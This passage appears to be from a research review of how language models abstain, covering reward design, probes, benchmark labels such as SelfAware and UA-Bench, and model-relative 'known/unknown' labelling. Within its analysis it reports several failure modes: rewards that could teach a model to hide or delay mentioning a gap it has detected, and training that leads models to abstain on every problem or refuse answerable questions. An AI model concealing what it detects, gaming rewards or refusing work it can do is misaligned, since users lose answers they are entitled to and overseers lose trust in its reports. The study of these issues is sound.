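Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero.

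If a model identifies the gap in sentence 10, it scores 0.92 for stopping at sentence 12 and abstaining, 0.63 for continuing to sentence 40 and then abstaining correctly, and only 0.13 for continuing to sentence 40 and giving a wrong answer. The lowest score directly penalizes what s1.1 did with the ladder.

But a model that gives a wrong answer without ever mentioning the gap earns 0.5, so the reward could teach a model not to mention gaps it has detected. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a model could also exploit the reward by delaying the mention. They found that training mostly shortened the reasoning and didn't make the first mention come later.

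They trained four small models, with 60% unanswerable questions in the mix, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One depended only on whether the model was right, and the other also deducted points for length. These are the results on AbstentionBench for the three 4B models:

| Reward | Recall: subjective and false-premise questions | Recall: other questions | Accuracy: subjective and false-premise sets | Accuracy: other sets |
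|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Being right, minus length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| Being right only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |

All three rewards raised recall. SURE raised it least, but it preserved accuracy on answerable questions here and shortened the reasoning by 44% across both benchmarks. Most of the improvement in abstention seems to come from including unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for recognizing them. Song, Shi and Zhao found much the same in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* when they added such problems to maths training.

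SURE raised recall by 17.5 points across all four models and both benchmarks according to the results, though the abstract gives 14.7%. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. On another 1,000 questions, the SURE version of Qwen3 4B abstained on 18% of the answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues compare that with 33% for a rival method, but not with the original model's rate.

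### When always abstaining becomes the easy option

Rewarding abstention can cause the opposite problem, too much abstention. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for solving a maths problem, 0 for a wrong answer and an intermediate amount, c, for saying "I don't know". A model should then answer if it thinks its chance of being right is above c, and abstain otherwise. With standard reinforcement learning, some models instead learned to abstain on every problem.

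This happens because the training works by comparing several sampled replies to each problem. Once a model almost always abstains, hardly any of them attempts the problem, so there is almost nothing to learn from. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where p_S is the chance of a correct answer and p_E the chance of a wrong one. The first term falls steeply as correct answers become rare, which keeps up the pressure to solve problems even when the model nearly always abstains.

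On problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with training that rewarded only success. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more willing to abstain while it still answers most of the problems it can solve. All of these problems have answers, though, so AbstentionBench would score every abstention on them as a mistake.

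## Do models detect their own ignorance or recognise a type of question?

SelfAware was meant to measure whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge, but a high score has two possible explanations. A model that replies "nobody knows" to "Are we alone in the universe?" may have detected that it has no answer, or it may have recognised from the wording that this is a speculative question, which people usually answer that way. Both explanations predict the same reply on SelfAware. They predict different replies to a question that looks ordinary but that the model can't answer, such as one about an obscure scientist's birthday. The model would abstain if it detected its own ignorance, but guess if it only recognised types of question.

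### The reading-comprehension criticism

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo argue that models recognise a type of question. One of their examples is "Do you like to go to the mountains?" SelfAware labels this type of question unanswerable regardless of which model or person is answering and how much they know about mountains. The label can therefore be predicted from the question alone, which a person would do using reading comprehension rather than self-awareness.

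They are right about the labels, but SelfAware would also penalize a model with perfect self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 42% of the answerable questions in a sample Wagner tested. Suppose it could predict exactly which questions it would get wrong, and abstained on those as well as on every unanswerable one. It would abstain on about 1,355 of SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, and its F1 would be only 60%. A model that correctly sorted the questions by type and guessed at every answerable one would score 100%.

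"Reading comprehension" is a little too narrow a description, though, because a reader can't always tell from the wording of a scientific question whether scientists have settled it. Telling whether they have takes knowledge of the world, which is still different from knowledge of one's own ignorance.

### What a probe can learn from the wording

To look past a model's replies, researchers use probes. As a language model reads a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. (In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.) A probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. In a typical design, the researcher records the list h at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and fits weights w and b so that

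$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for unanswerable questions and close to 0 for answerable ones. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher then tries the probe on new questions.

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Wagner's probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on SelfAware for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. However, a classifier that used only the words of the questions scored 0.87. In *Knowing When Not to Answer: Cross-Domain and Multi-Turn Generalization of Latent Underspecification Signals*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) got 0.94 with a similar word-based classifier. A classifier can therefore achieve most of a probe's performance on SelfAware from vocabulary alone.

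KUQ doesn't help answer this question, because the word-based classifier also scored 0.94 there. The classifier still scored 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on either dataset and tested on the other, which isn't surprising because both draw their answerable questions from the same sources.

Kamiński and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the words. New probes on the remainder still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the activations contain something beyond vocabulary. But it could be an understanding that a question is philosophical, which simple word statistics only partly capture. The control can't distinguish this understanding of the question from the model's knowledge of its own ignorance, and Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully remove the difference in genre.

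### How much remains without the question's cues

Seo and colleagues tried to measure the model's own contribution using factual questions that all have answers. They used a probe to predict from Llama 3 8B's activations whether its answer would be correct. This is closer to self-knowledge than SelfAware's task, but much of the prediction can still be made from the question alone.

In ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, Llama gets nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others, so a probe can predict these results well by identifying the subject. In Mintaka, another set of factual questions, Llama gets 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Faulty answer keys also create cues. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a probe may learn to predict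 failure whenever a question asks about someone's field.

To estimate the effect of such cues, Seo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict Llama's success from the output of sBERT, a very small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Because sBERT has little factual knowledge and no access to Llama, they attribute the classifier's success to the question alone. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect and subtract it from the probe's score to estimate what Llama's own state contributes.

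They repeated the comparison after reducing the cues, either by testing on subjects absent from the training data or by removing easily guessed types of question, such as yes-or-no ones. These are the AUROC scores:

| Dataset | Original: question only | Original: Llama's activations | Fewer cues: question only | Fewer cues: Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
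| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. With unfamiliar subjects it accounts for 37%, but the probe's total score is also much lower. Llama's activations add something in every comparison, between about 0.06 and 0.18. (The paper gives a gain of 0.085 on Mintaka's original questions, but its own two scores imply 0.104.)

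The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the two sources of information add up. sBERT may also miss cues that Llama picks up, which would make Llama look more self-aware than it is. On the other hand, sBERT may pick up how famous a person is. Fame is a property of the question, but it is also a sensible reason for a model to predict that it knows the answer.

Seo and colleagues tested a much simpler signal, the probabilities of Llama's most likely first tokens when it was told to answer in one word. These predicted success on ParaRel's unfamiliar subjects with an AUROC of 0.73, slightly better than the probe's 0.70. A model's confidence in an answer seems to partly indicate whether it knows the answer, though confidence is less useful for spotting questions that have no answer.

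### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner tested both kinds of signal on the same SelfAware questions. For each of the five models, he took equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, 300 in total for most models, and asked for an answer in a few words. He then sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. The models got between 28% and 42% of the answerable questions right.

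One signal was the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The other was the answerability probe, which read its activations before it answered. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardized units, with higher numbers meaning "more confident" or "more answerable":

| Signal | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
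| Confidence in the answer | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest, but barely separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The probe can identify unanswerable questions, but for the answerable ones it barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. Results for the other four models were much the same.

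This is why a single threshold fails. If a system answers only when confidence is high, it must withhold many correct answers to avoid answering unanswerable questions. If it instead answers whenever the probe indicates that a question is answerable, it will answer many of the questions that the model gets wrong.

The middle column is also the best evidence on what a SelfAware score means. It covers questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, so a signal of ignorance should put them near the unanswerable ones. Instead, the probe puts them next to the questions the model got right, so it apparently detects a type of question in SelfAware.

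The probe's training labels put correct and wrong answers together, which might have forced this result. Wagner therefore trained another version without any wrongly answered questions. It still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

The models do have some self-knowledge, however. A separate probe, trained to predict whether an answer would be correct, scored between 0.59 and 0.88, and did best on Llama-3.1-8B. The activations can therefore contain information about both the type of question and whether the model would answer it correctly, but a SelfAware score mostly reflects the type of question.

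When models were asked directly how likely they were to answer a question correctly, their stated chances separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

Wagner proposes answering only when confidence and answerability each exceed a separate threshold. He required strong statistical evidence that the system would answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, this policy met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for confidence alone. A learned combination of the two signals kept 81%.

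These percentages are based on only 16 correct answers, so they represent 12, 5 and 13 answers. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random data splits, the two-threshold policy kept 59% on average. He claims that it was the only policy to meet both limits on Qwen2.5-14B, but his table shows that the answerability threshold alone also met them. The case for using two signals is sound, but the practical benefit is still uncertain.

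### Does the signal carry over to other questions?

CREPE is a harder test because people on the same Reddit forum wrote both its sound questions and those with false premises. Wagner used 500 of each:

| Signal | AUROC on CREPE, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
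| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The probes still beat predictions made from the words alone, so they detect more than vocabulary. But their scores on CREPE are far below the 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. CREPE's disputed labels and hard-to-check premises probably explain some of the drop. Wagner couldn't repeat the comparison of correct and wrong answers on CREPE because its long answers have no simple answer key.

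Wagner got closer to testing ignorance by asking for the same facts about different countries, changing only the country's name. Some countries were well known, and he expected small models to be unreliable on others, such as Nauru and Comoros. Signals inside Gemma separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for confidence. Wagner chose the "unknown" countries by their prominence and didn't first check which questions Gemma could answer, so the signal might just reflect fame. But it still scored 0.96 on 30 groups of questions about capitals where his measure of prominence didn't help. This is promising evidence of something closer to self-knowledge, though it comes from a small test of one model.

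Kamiński and colleagues took probes trained on SelfAware and tested them on SUM, the altered maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The probes scored only 0.46 to 0.57, about the same as guessing, whereas probes trained on one set of unanswerable maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. If models had a general internal signal for "I can't answer this", the SelfAware probes should also have detected when a maths problem lacked a number.

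This suggests separate signals but isn't conclusive. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the effect of wording, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They regard the question as unresolved.

### Recognizing a flaw and answering anyway

In maths, a model may detect that something is missing and still give an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2026), gave five reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM and told them to say "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained correctly on 18% to 52% of the problems, made up an answer on 17% to 29%, and reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens on the remaining 31% to 54%.

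Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an answer. The models correctly abstained at some point in 19% to 47% of the attempts that had ended in a made-up answer, and in 53% to 85% of those that had never finished. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models gave a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of the problems they had failed.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt tells the model that the problem has a flaw. Using the same prompt with sound problems would show how often the model invents a flaw. The models also said "I don't know" at only 6% to 37% of the interruptions in failed attempts, compared with 70% to 87% in successful ones. "Err knowingly" therefore seems too strong for many of these failures, in which the recognition was intermittent.

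The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning. The probes became more accurate at separating answerable from unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on, and their accuracy exceeded 80% for most models by the end. By then, however, a model may have written that something is missing, as s1.1 did with the ladder in AbstentionBench, so a probe could be detecting the model's own remarks.

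Kamiński and colleagues probed one of the same models before it wrote anything and still got an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM. Wording is also unlikely to explain this result, because SUM pairs each altered problem with a nearly identical sound one, and their word-based classifier did worse than guessing. The evidence for an internal signal is therefore much better on SUM than on SelfAware.

To make use of this signal, Liu and colleagues ran a probe at the end of each segment of reasoning. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning that information might be missing, forbade assumptions and ended the reasoning. These are the results on SUM's test set, which has 284 problems of each kind:

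| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Correct reason given | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 14.4% → 53.2% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 19.4% → 61.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 33.5% → 62.7% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 41.9% → 64.4% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 48.2% → 69.0% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

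These are large gains with little loss of accuracy. The written warning accounted for most of the increase. In three models tested further, the warning without the early stop raised abstention by 26 to 29 points, while the early stop without the warning raised it by 9 to 22.

The probe was still useful for deciding when to insert the warning. Using an interim answer of "I don't know" as the trigger instead raised abstention less in all three models. Inserting the same warning at random points would further test how much the timing matters.

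*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses the same failure without a probe. Its method makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it judges the question unanswerable.

### A readable signal may have no effect

A probe shows that researchers can extract some information from a model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, they have to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

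Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used two probes for each of seven models on maths problems. One predicted whether a problem was really unsolvable, and the other predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable in its reply. They call these "knowledge" and "verbalization", although the first name assumes that a model knows whatever a probe can detect in it.

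They then pushed the activations in the directions the probes found. A strong push made Qwen3-4B abstain more often, but it did so on solvable problems too, where abstention rose from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Pushing only when the knowledge probe indicated a flaw avoided most of this harm. The method also worked on a larger Qwen model.

In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the push changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models abstained. Xiros and colleagues conclude that these directions don't control abstention in those two models. Some other part of the activations might control it, but a high probe score wouldn't help identify that part.

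Lavi, Milo and Geva avoid this problem in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They add each candidate direction to the model's activations and keep the one that most increases its tendency to abstain. This links the direction to the model's behaviour from the start, but doesn't show whether it represents ignorance or a type of question.

A signal that the model doesn't use can still be useful to an outside program. Kamiński and colleagues built a program that replaces the model's answer with an abstention whenever a probe flags the question. To see whether the probes would generalize, they trained each one on kinds of unanswerable question other than the kind it was tested on. Across four models, the share of questions handled correctly rose from 32–43% to 52–61%. But a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary did better, at 58–66%.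 In the two models they examined more closely, the program flagged 94–99% of the maths problems, half of which were answerable, and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions.

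## Labels that depend on the model being tested

GPT-4 got most of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong, yet SelfAware would count an honest "I don't know" on any of them as an over-abstention. The label describes the question, so it stays the same whether a model can answer all of these questions or none.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"*, by a team at Tsinghua University, makes this a general objection to SelfAware, KUQ and AbstentionBench. These benchmarks classify what is wrong with a question, but the team wants to find out why a particular model can't answer it, because the reason affects what should happen next. If someone asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, the model should ask for the weight. If someone asks who won a minor chess tournament in 1911 and the model doesn't know, searching the web is more likely to help than asking the user.

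Arora and colleagues encountered the problem when they tested their cautious maths model on AbstentionBench. They point out that the benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so it has no class for a question that has an answer the model cannot find.

They kept the labels anyway. The model's average F1 was 0.472 when the prompt told it to be optimistic and 0.677 when the prompt told it to avoid guessing, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3-4B. A program that always abstains would score about 0.62 on all 8,220 questions pooled, so even the best result is a modest success. The comparison with the ordinary model is rough, because one model's abstentions were identified by an exact phrase and the other's by an LLM judge.

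### Fixed zones in Know2Guess

The aim of Know2Guess, the benchmark by Meng and colleagues, is to locate a model's "knowledge boundary", but its four zones are the same for every model:

| Zone | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | Better-known facts from public datasets |
| B | 300 | Less well-known facts from public datasets |
| C | 240 | Public questions with a distraction or indirect wording added |
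| D | 240 | Questions with no supported answer |

How well known a fact is gives a reasonable guess about whether a model will know it. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 61% of the test questions in zone A and 37% of those in zone B. But there were about 147 questions in zone A that it didn't answer correctly and 101 in zone B that it did, so the zones are a poor match for what this model knows.

The results for Qwen3-8B suggest how many sensible abstentions a fixed label can penalize. Of the 867 answerable test questions, the model answered 297 correctly and 258 incorrectly, and abstained on 312. Meng and colleagues call all 312 abstentions unnecessary. But 46% of the answers the model gave were wrong. If it would have done no better on the questions it declined, at least 145 of its abstentions avoided a wrong answer.

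In zone D, the fixed label is right for every model. Of its 240 questions, 96 are about invented people, works or events, 84 combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, and 60 leave out a needed fact. Llama-3-8B abstained on 40% of the test questions with a missing fact, 4% of those about invented things, and none of those with unsupported combinations. It seems to detect that a question is incomplete much more often than it detects that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

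Even here, an abstention is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A simple classifier given only the words of the questions separated zone D from the other zones with an AUROC of 0.98. Meng and colleagues warn that a model may abstain because it recognizes how they built the questions.

### Unknown to everyone, or unknown to one model

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* gives a formal version of the distinction. It starts from a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, together with all the question-and-answer pairs that could express it. A model passes on a pair if it gives the right answer with a probability above a chosen threshold. There are then four types of knowledge:

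| Type | Definition in words |
|---|---|
| Known whatever the prompt | The model passes on every pair that the researcher tries |
| Known, but sensitive to the prompt | The model passes on at least one possible pair, but fails on at least one that the researcher tries |
| Unknown to this model | People know the fact, but the model fails on every possible pair |
| Unknown to everyone | There is no question-and-answer pair to try |

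In these terms, an obscure fact that GPT-4 lacks is unknown to one model, while nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe. A benchmark that scored these two cases separately would largely meet the objection.

The survey draws all four types from the set of human knowledge. Nothing in that set can be unknown to everyone, so taken literally, the definition leaves the last type empty. An easy fix is to start from all facts, whether or not anybody knows them.

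The definitions also count lucky guesses as knowledge. One question-answer pair for the fact about Canberra is "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" with the answer "yes". A model that answers "yes" to every question gets this pair right, so the fact counts as known to it. A better definition would also require the model to reject false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital.

False premises and subjective questions are harder to fit into these categories. People know that no linguist invented the lightbulb, so this isn't a fact that nobody knows, and a model can have all the relevant facts and still answer "Thomas Edison". "Is tea better than coffee?" isn't a factual question, but the survey discusses ambiguous and controversial questions under knowledge that nobody has. It treats outdated facts as gaps in a particular model's knowledge, which fits the example of the mayor of Northbridge,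 where the right label depended on each system's knowledge cut-off and search tool.

These cases don't fit because the definitions classify facts, and a benchmark has to classify questions. A question can be faulty even when the model has every fact it needs. A benchmark whose labels depend on the model therefore also needs a separate label for faulty questions.

### Labels from a model's own answers

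Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, took their labels from the model's own performance. They called the dataset Idk, for "I don't know", and built it from TriviaQA:

1. They put each question to Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, and sampled ten replies.
2. A program marked a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. On TriviaQA, this method agrees with human judgement about 90% of the time.
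3. If all ten replies were correct, the question counted as known, and one of those replies became the training answer.
4. If any reply was wrong, the question counted as unknown, and the training answer was a fixed sentence saying that the question is beyond the model's knowledge.
5. They trained the model on these answers, then tested it on 11,313 other questions that they had labelled in the same way.

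R-Tuning, which came slightly earlier, likewise based its training labels on which questions the model had got wrong.

In the Idk test set, 45% of the questions counted as known to Llama-2-7b-chat. The share was higher for the larger Llama 2 models, so the same question could be unknown to one model and known to another.

Cheng and colleagues measured a "truthful rate", the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines to answer when they are labelled unknown. Telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know gave a rate of 66.9%. Fine-tuning on the Idk answers raised it to 74.8%. The best method sampled ten replies from a fine-tuned model, used a second model trained to rate replies to pick one, and reached 79.0%.

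Fine-tuning also made the model much too cautious. It refused about 43% of the questions labeled "known", which it could reliably answer before. These refusals made up 19% of all the questions.

The truthful rate is less impressive when compared with that of a program that always refuses, which would score 55% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, where Llama-2-7b-chat knew only a quarter of the answers, the program would score 75.4%, higher than the best trained model's 72.3%. Scores based on labels made from a model's own answers therefore need to be compared with the score for always refusing, as scores on SelfAware do.

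The labels also depend on the chosen threshold. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown here, but would count as known if nine were enough. Cheng and colleagues found that the truthful rate rose with the threshold, and concluded that a high threshold helps the model to distinguish what it knows. Some of this rise comes from the scoring method. A correct answer always counts as truthful, even on a question labelled unknown, so when a stricter threshold relabels a question as unknown, the model can score on it by either answering correctly or declining to answer.

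When Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on labels from other models of similar size instead of its own, its truthful rate fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and to 61.9% with Baichuan's. This supports the view that each model needs its own labels. But the other models' datasets also contained more questions labelled unknown, so some of the drop may come from training on more refusals. Giving every dataset the same share of unknown questions would separate the two effects.

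### UA-Bench: a fault in the question or a limit of the model

UA-Bench, the benchmark in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, uses a fixed label for faulty questions and a model-relative one for ignorance. It has over 3,500 questions from six sources:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GAIA; 1,000 questions from MuSiQue | SelfAware |
| Reasoning | Olympiad maths problems from OlympiadBench | GSM8K and MATH problems with a missing premise, from Fan and colleagues |

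GAIA and MuSiQue questions require several facts, which a person would typically look up on the web or in documents. UA-Bench gives the models only the question, without tools, so they fail most of these questions.

The model must end its response with an answer, "data uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or "model uncertain" if the question has a single right answer but the model isn't confident of finding it without tools. A program reads this final line, so identifying abstentions doesn't require an LLM judge.

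Asking for a reason doesn't seem to change how often models abstain. In a comparison of two models on GAIA, the share of questions they declined was about the same whether the prompt offered both labels or only "I don't know".

All questions from the unanswerable sources are labeled "data uncertain" in advance. The label "model uncertain" is correct for an answerable question only when the model under test fails to answer it, so no question has that label in advance.

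### A worked score

Let N be the number of unanswerable questions and M the number of answerable questions that the model fails. Say the model responds "data uncertain" to H of the unanswerable questions, which is correct, and to A of the failed ones, which is a false alarm. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{H/N}{H/N + A/M}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{H}{N},$$

and F1 combines the two in the usual way. Using shares instead of counts keeps precision from depending on how many questions the model happens to fail.

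Suppose the model has 700 hits among 1,000 unanswerable questions and 100 false alarms among 500 failed questions. The shares are 70% and 20%, so precision is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20), or 77.8%. Recall is 70%, and F1 is 73.7%. The score for "model uncertain" swaps the two groups, so a hit is a failed question that the model attributes to its own limits.

A program that always prints "data uncertain" would have 100% recall and 50% precision for that label, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. This is only seven points below the F1 of the model in the example, although the program's F1 for model uncertainty would be zero.

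### What the models could tell apart

The team reports results for 18 models, but counts three Qwen3 models twice because it ran them with thinking on and off. These are some of the results, with F1 scores for the two kinds of uncertainty:

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: data / model uncertainty | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: data / model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2% / 66.6% | 38.1% | 82.3% / 80.6% |
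| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 66.9% / 30.2% | 37.2% | 74.9% / 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2% / 67.4% | 62.5% | 82.5% / 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0% / 29.0% | 89.8% | 57.6% / 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 18.0% | 73.2% / 53.2% | 78.9% | 70.4% / 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 14.4% | 67.9% / 40.5% | 80.0% | 68.1% / 0.0% |

On the knowledge questions, every model scored higher for data uncertainty than for model uncertainty. The team concludes that models are better at identifying flawed questions than at reporting their own limits. This is plausible, but Gemini's 72.0% is only about five points above the program that always prints "data uncertain". On the reasoning questions, Gemini and five other models scored higher for model uncertainty, so the pattern isn't general.

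Some of the mistakes are easy to recognize. One question asks for a joke that somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The page's history contains a definite answer, but models that didn't have it tended to call the question vague or impossible to verify. Models made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that omits how much either of them makes. They often introduced symbols for the missing amounts, then attributed their failure to solve for them to their own limitations.

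The most striking result is that Qwen3-235B's score for model uncertainty on the reasoning questions fell from 84.8% to 0.0% with thinking. These are two separately trained versions, however, so the difference can't be put down to thinking alone. The three models that the team ran in both modes offer a better comparison:

| Model uncertainty, thinking off → on | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
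| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 35.6% | 24.5% → 18.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2% → 65.0% | 52.2% → 35.0% |

Thinking lowered all three models' scores on maths but raised two models' scores on factual questions. The team suggests that models trained to reason learn to treat questions as solvable, so they attribute a failure to find a solution to the question. A score of zero means only that the model never attributed a failure to itself, so it doesn't establish this explanation. The model could have attributed each failure to the question or given a wrong answer.

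### Problems with UA-Bench's labels

If UA-Bench includes "Are we alone in the universe?", the expected reply is "data uncertain", because UA-Bench gives that label to every question from SelfAware. The prompt, however, limits that reply to questions that all the world's knowledge couldn't settle because their wording is ambiguous or incomplete. This question is clearly worded and has one right answer, so a careful model could reasonably choose "model uncertain" and be marked wrong.

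The team doesn't say which of SelfAware's categories it kept. In the sample Yin and colleagues reviewed, 40% of the unanswerable questions were about unsettled science or the future, so the problem could affect a large part of the knowledge score. A third label for "nobody knows" would fix it.

One of the published examples is also doubtful. The question is what people born deaf hear when they think, and the expected reply is "data uncertain". Before training, a model replied that it lacked access to current studies and chose "model uncertain", which counted as an error. But deaf people can tell researchers how they think, so pointing to missing evidence seems fair.

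UA-Bench's definition of failure creates a different problem. When a model responds "model uncertain" to an answerable question, it hasn't given a correct answer, so the question apparently counts as one of its failures and the response as a correct diagnosis. A model could get perfect scores for both kinds of uncertainty by declining every question with the right label, even if it could answer every answerable question correctly.

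This probably affects the real results too. On the knowledge questions, models were more accurate when the prompt made them answer, so they must have known or guessed some of the answers they otherwise declined to give. GPT-4o also got fewer of these questions right than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but scored much higher for model uncertainty. It may have declined more questions that it could have answered. Finding the failures in a separate run where the model must answer would prevent this. Cheng and colleagues do something similar by labeling each question before training the model to refuse.

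The sources also differ in difficulty, since the answerable maths problems are at olympiad level and many of the unanswerable ones are altered school problems. A model could do fairly well by labelling problems that look easy "data uncertain" and those that look hard "model uncertain". Removing premises from the olympiad problems would make this shortcut much less useful.

### Training a model to give the right reason

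The team also used reinforcement learning to teach two small Qwen3 models to use the two labels. Of the 5,000 training problems, 2,852 were ordinary maths problems, 554 were versions with a missing condition (labelled "data uncertain"), and 1,594 were much harder versions (labelled "model uncertain").

A correct answer or label earned 1 point, incorrectly saying "model uncertain" earned 0, and anything else lost 1 point. On ordinary problems, this matches the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a one-point penalty for errors.

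| Model | Knowledge: data / model uncertainty | Reasoning: data / model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 67.6% / 7.6% | 68.6% / 23.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after | 69.0% / 20.7% | 68.5% / 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) before | 60.8% / 35.6% | 47.4% / 18.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) after | 71.2% / 54.1% | 66.2% / 60.8% |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four comparisons, so the models didn't give up correct answers to achieve this. In contrast, when the team trained Qwen3-4B only on problems with answers, its reasoning score for data uncertainty fell from 68.6% to 21.4%. The formula implies that its recall fell from at least 52% to at most 24%. This loss is much larger than the two to four points that Li and colleagues measured on AbstentionBench after similar training of Qwen models.

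The "model uncertain" labels in the training data don't really depend on the model. A language model made ordinary problems harder, for instance by raising a limit to a million or asking for many decimal places, and another model checked that each problem still had a unique answer. Nobody checked that the Qwen models would fail them. A model could learn to say "model uncertain" whenever it sees a huge range of numbers, much as it could learn to recognize the kind of question that SelfAware labels unanswerable. The gains on factual questions, which have no such cues, suggest that the models learned more than that.

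Arora and colleagues avoided this issue when training their model. They never labelled a problem as too hard, and the model learned from its own successes and failures when to abstain. However, it had only one way to abstain, so it didn't learn to distinguish a faulty problem from one beyond its ability.

### The case for fixed labels

Labels that depend on the model also depend on chance. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try. The chance that it gets all ten tries right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Under the rule that Cheng and colleagues used, the question would count as known in about 60% of labelling runs and unknown in the other 40%, even though the model had not changed.

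The prompt also affects which questions a model answers correctly. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 41% of the answerable questions in Know2Guess with the standard prompt. With a prompt that asked only for a short answer, it correctly answered about 35%, as estimated from its score. A researcher who set the labels with one prompt and tested the model with the other would have the wrong labels for some questions.

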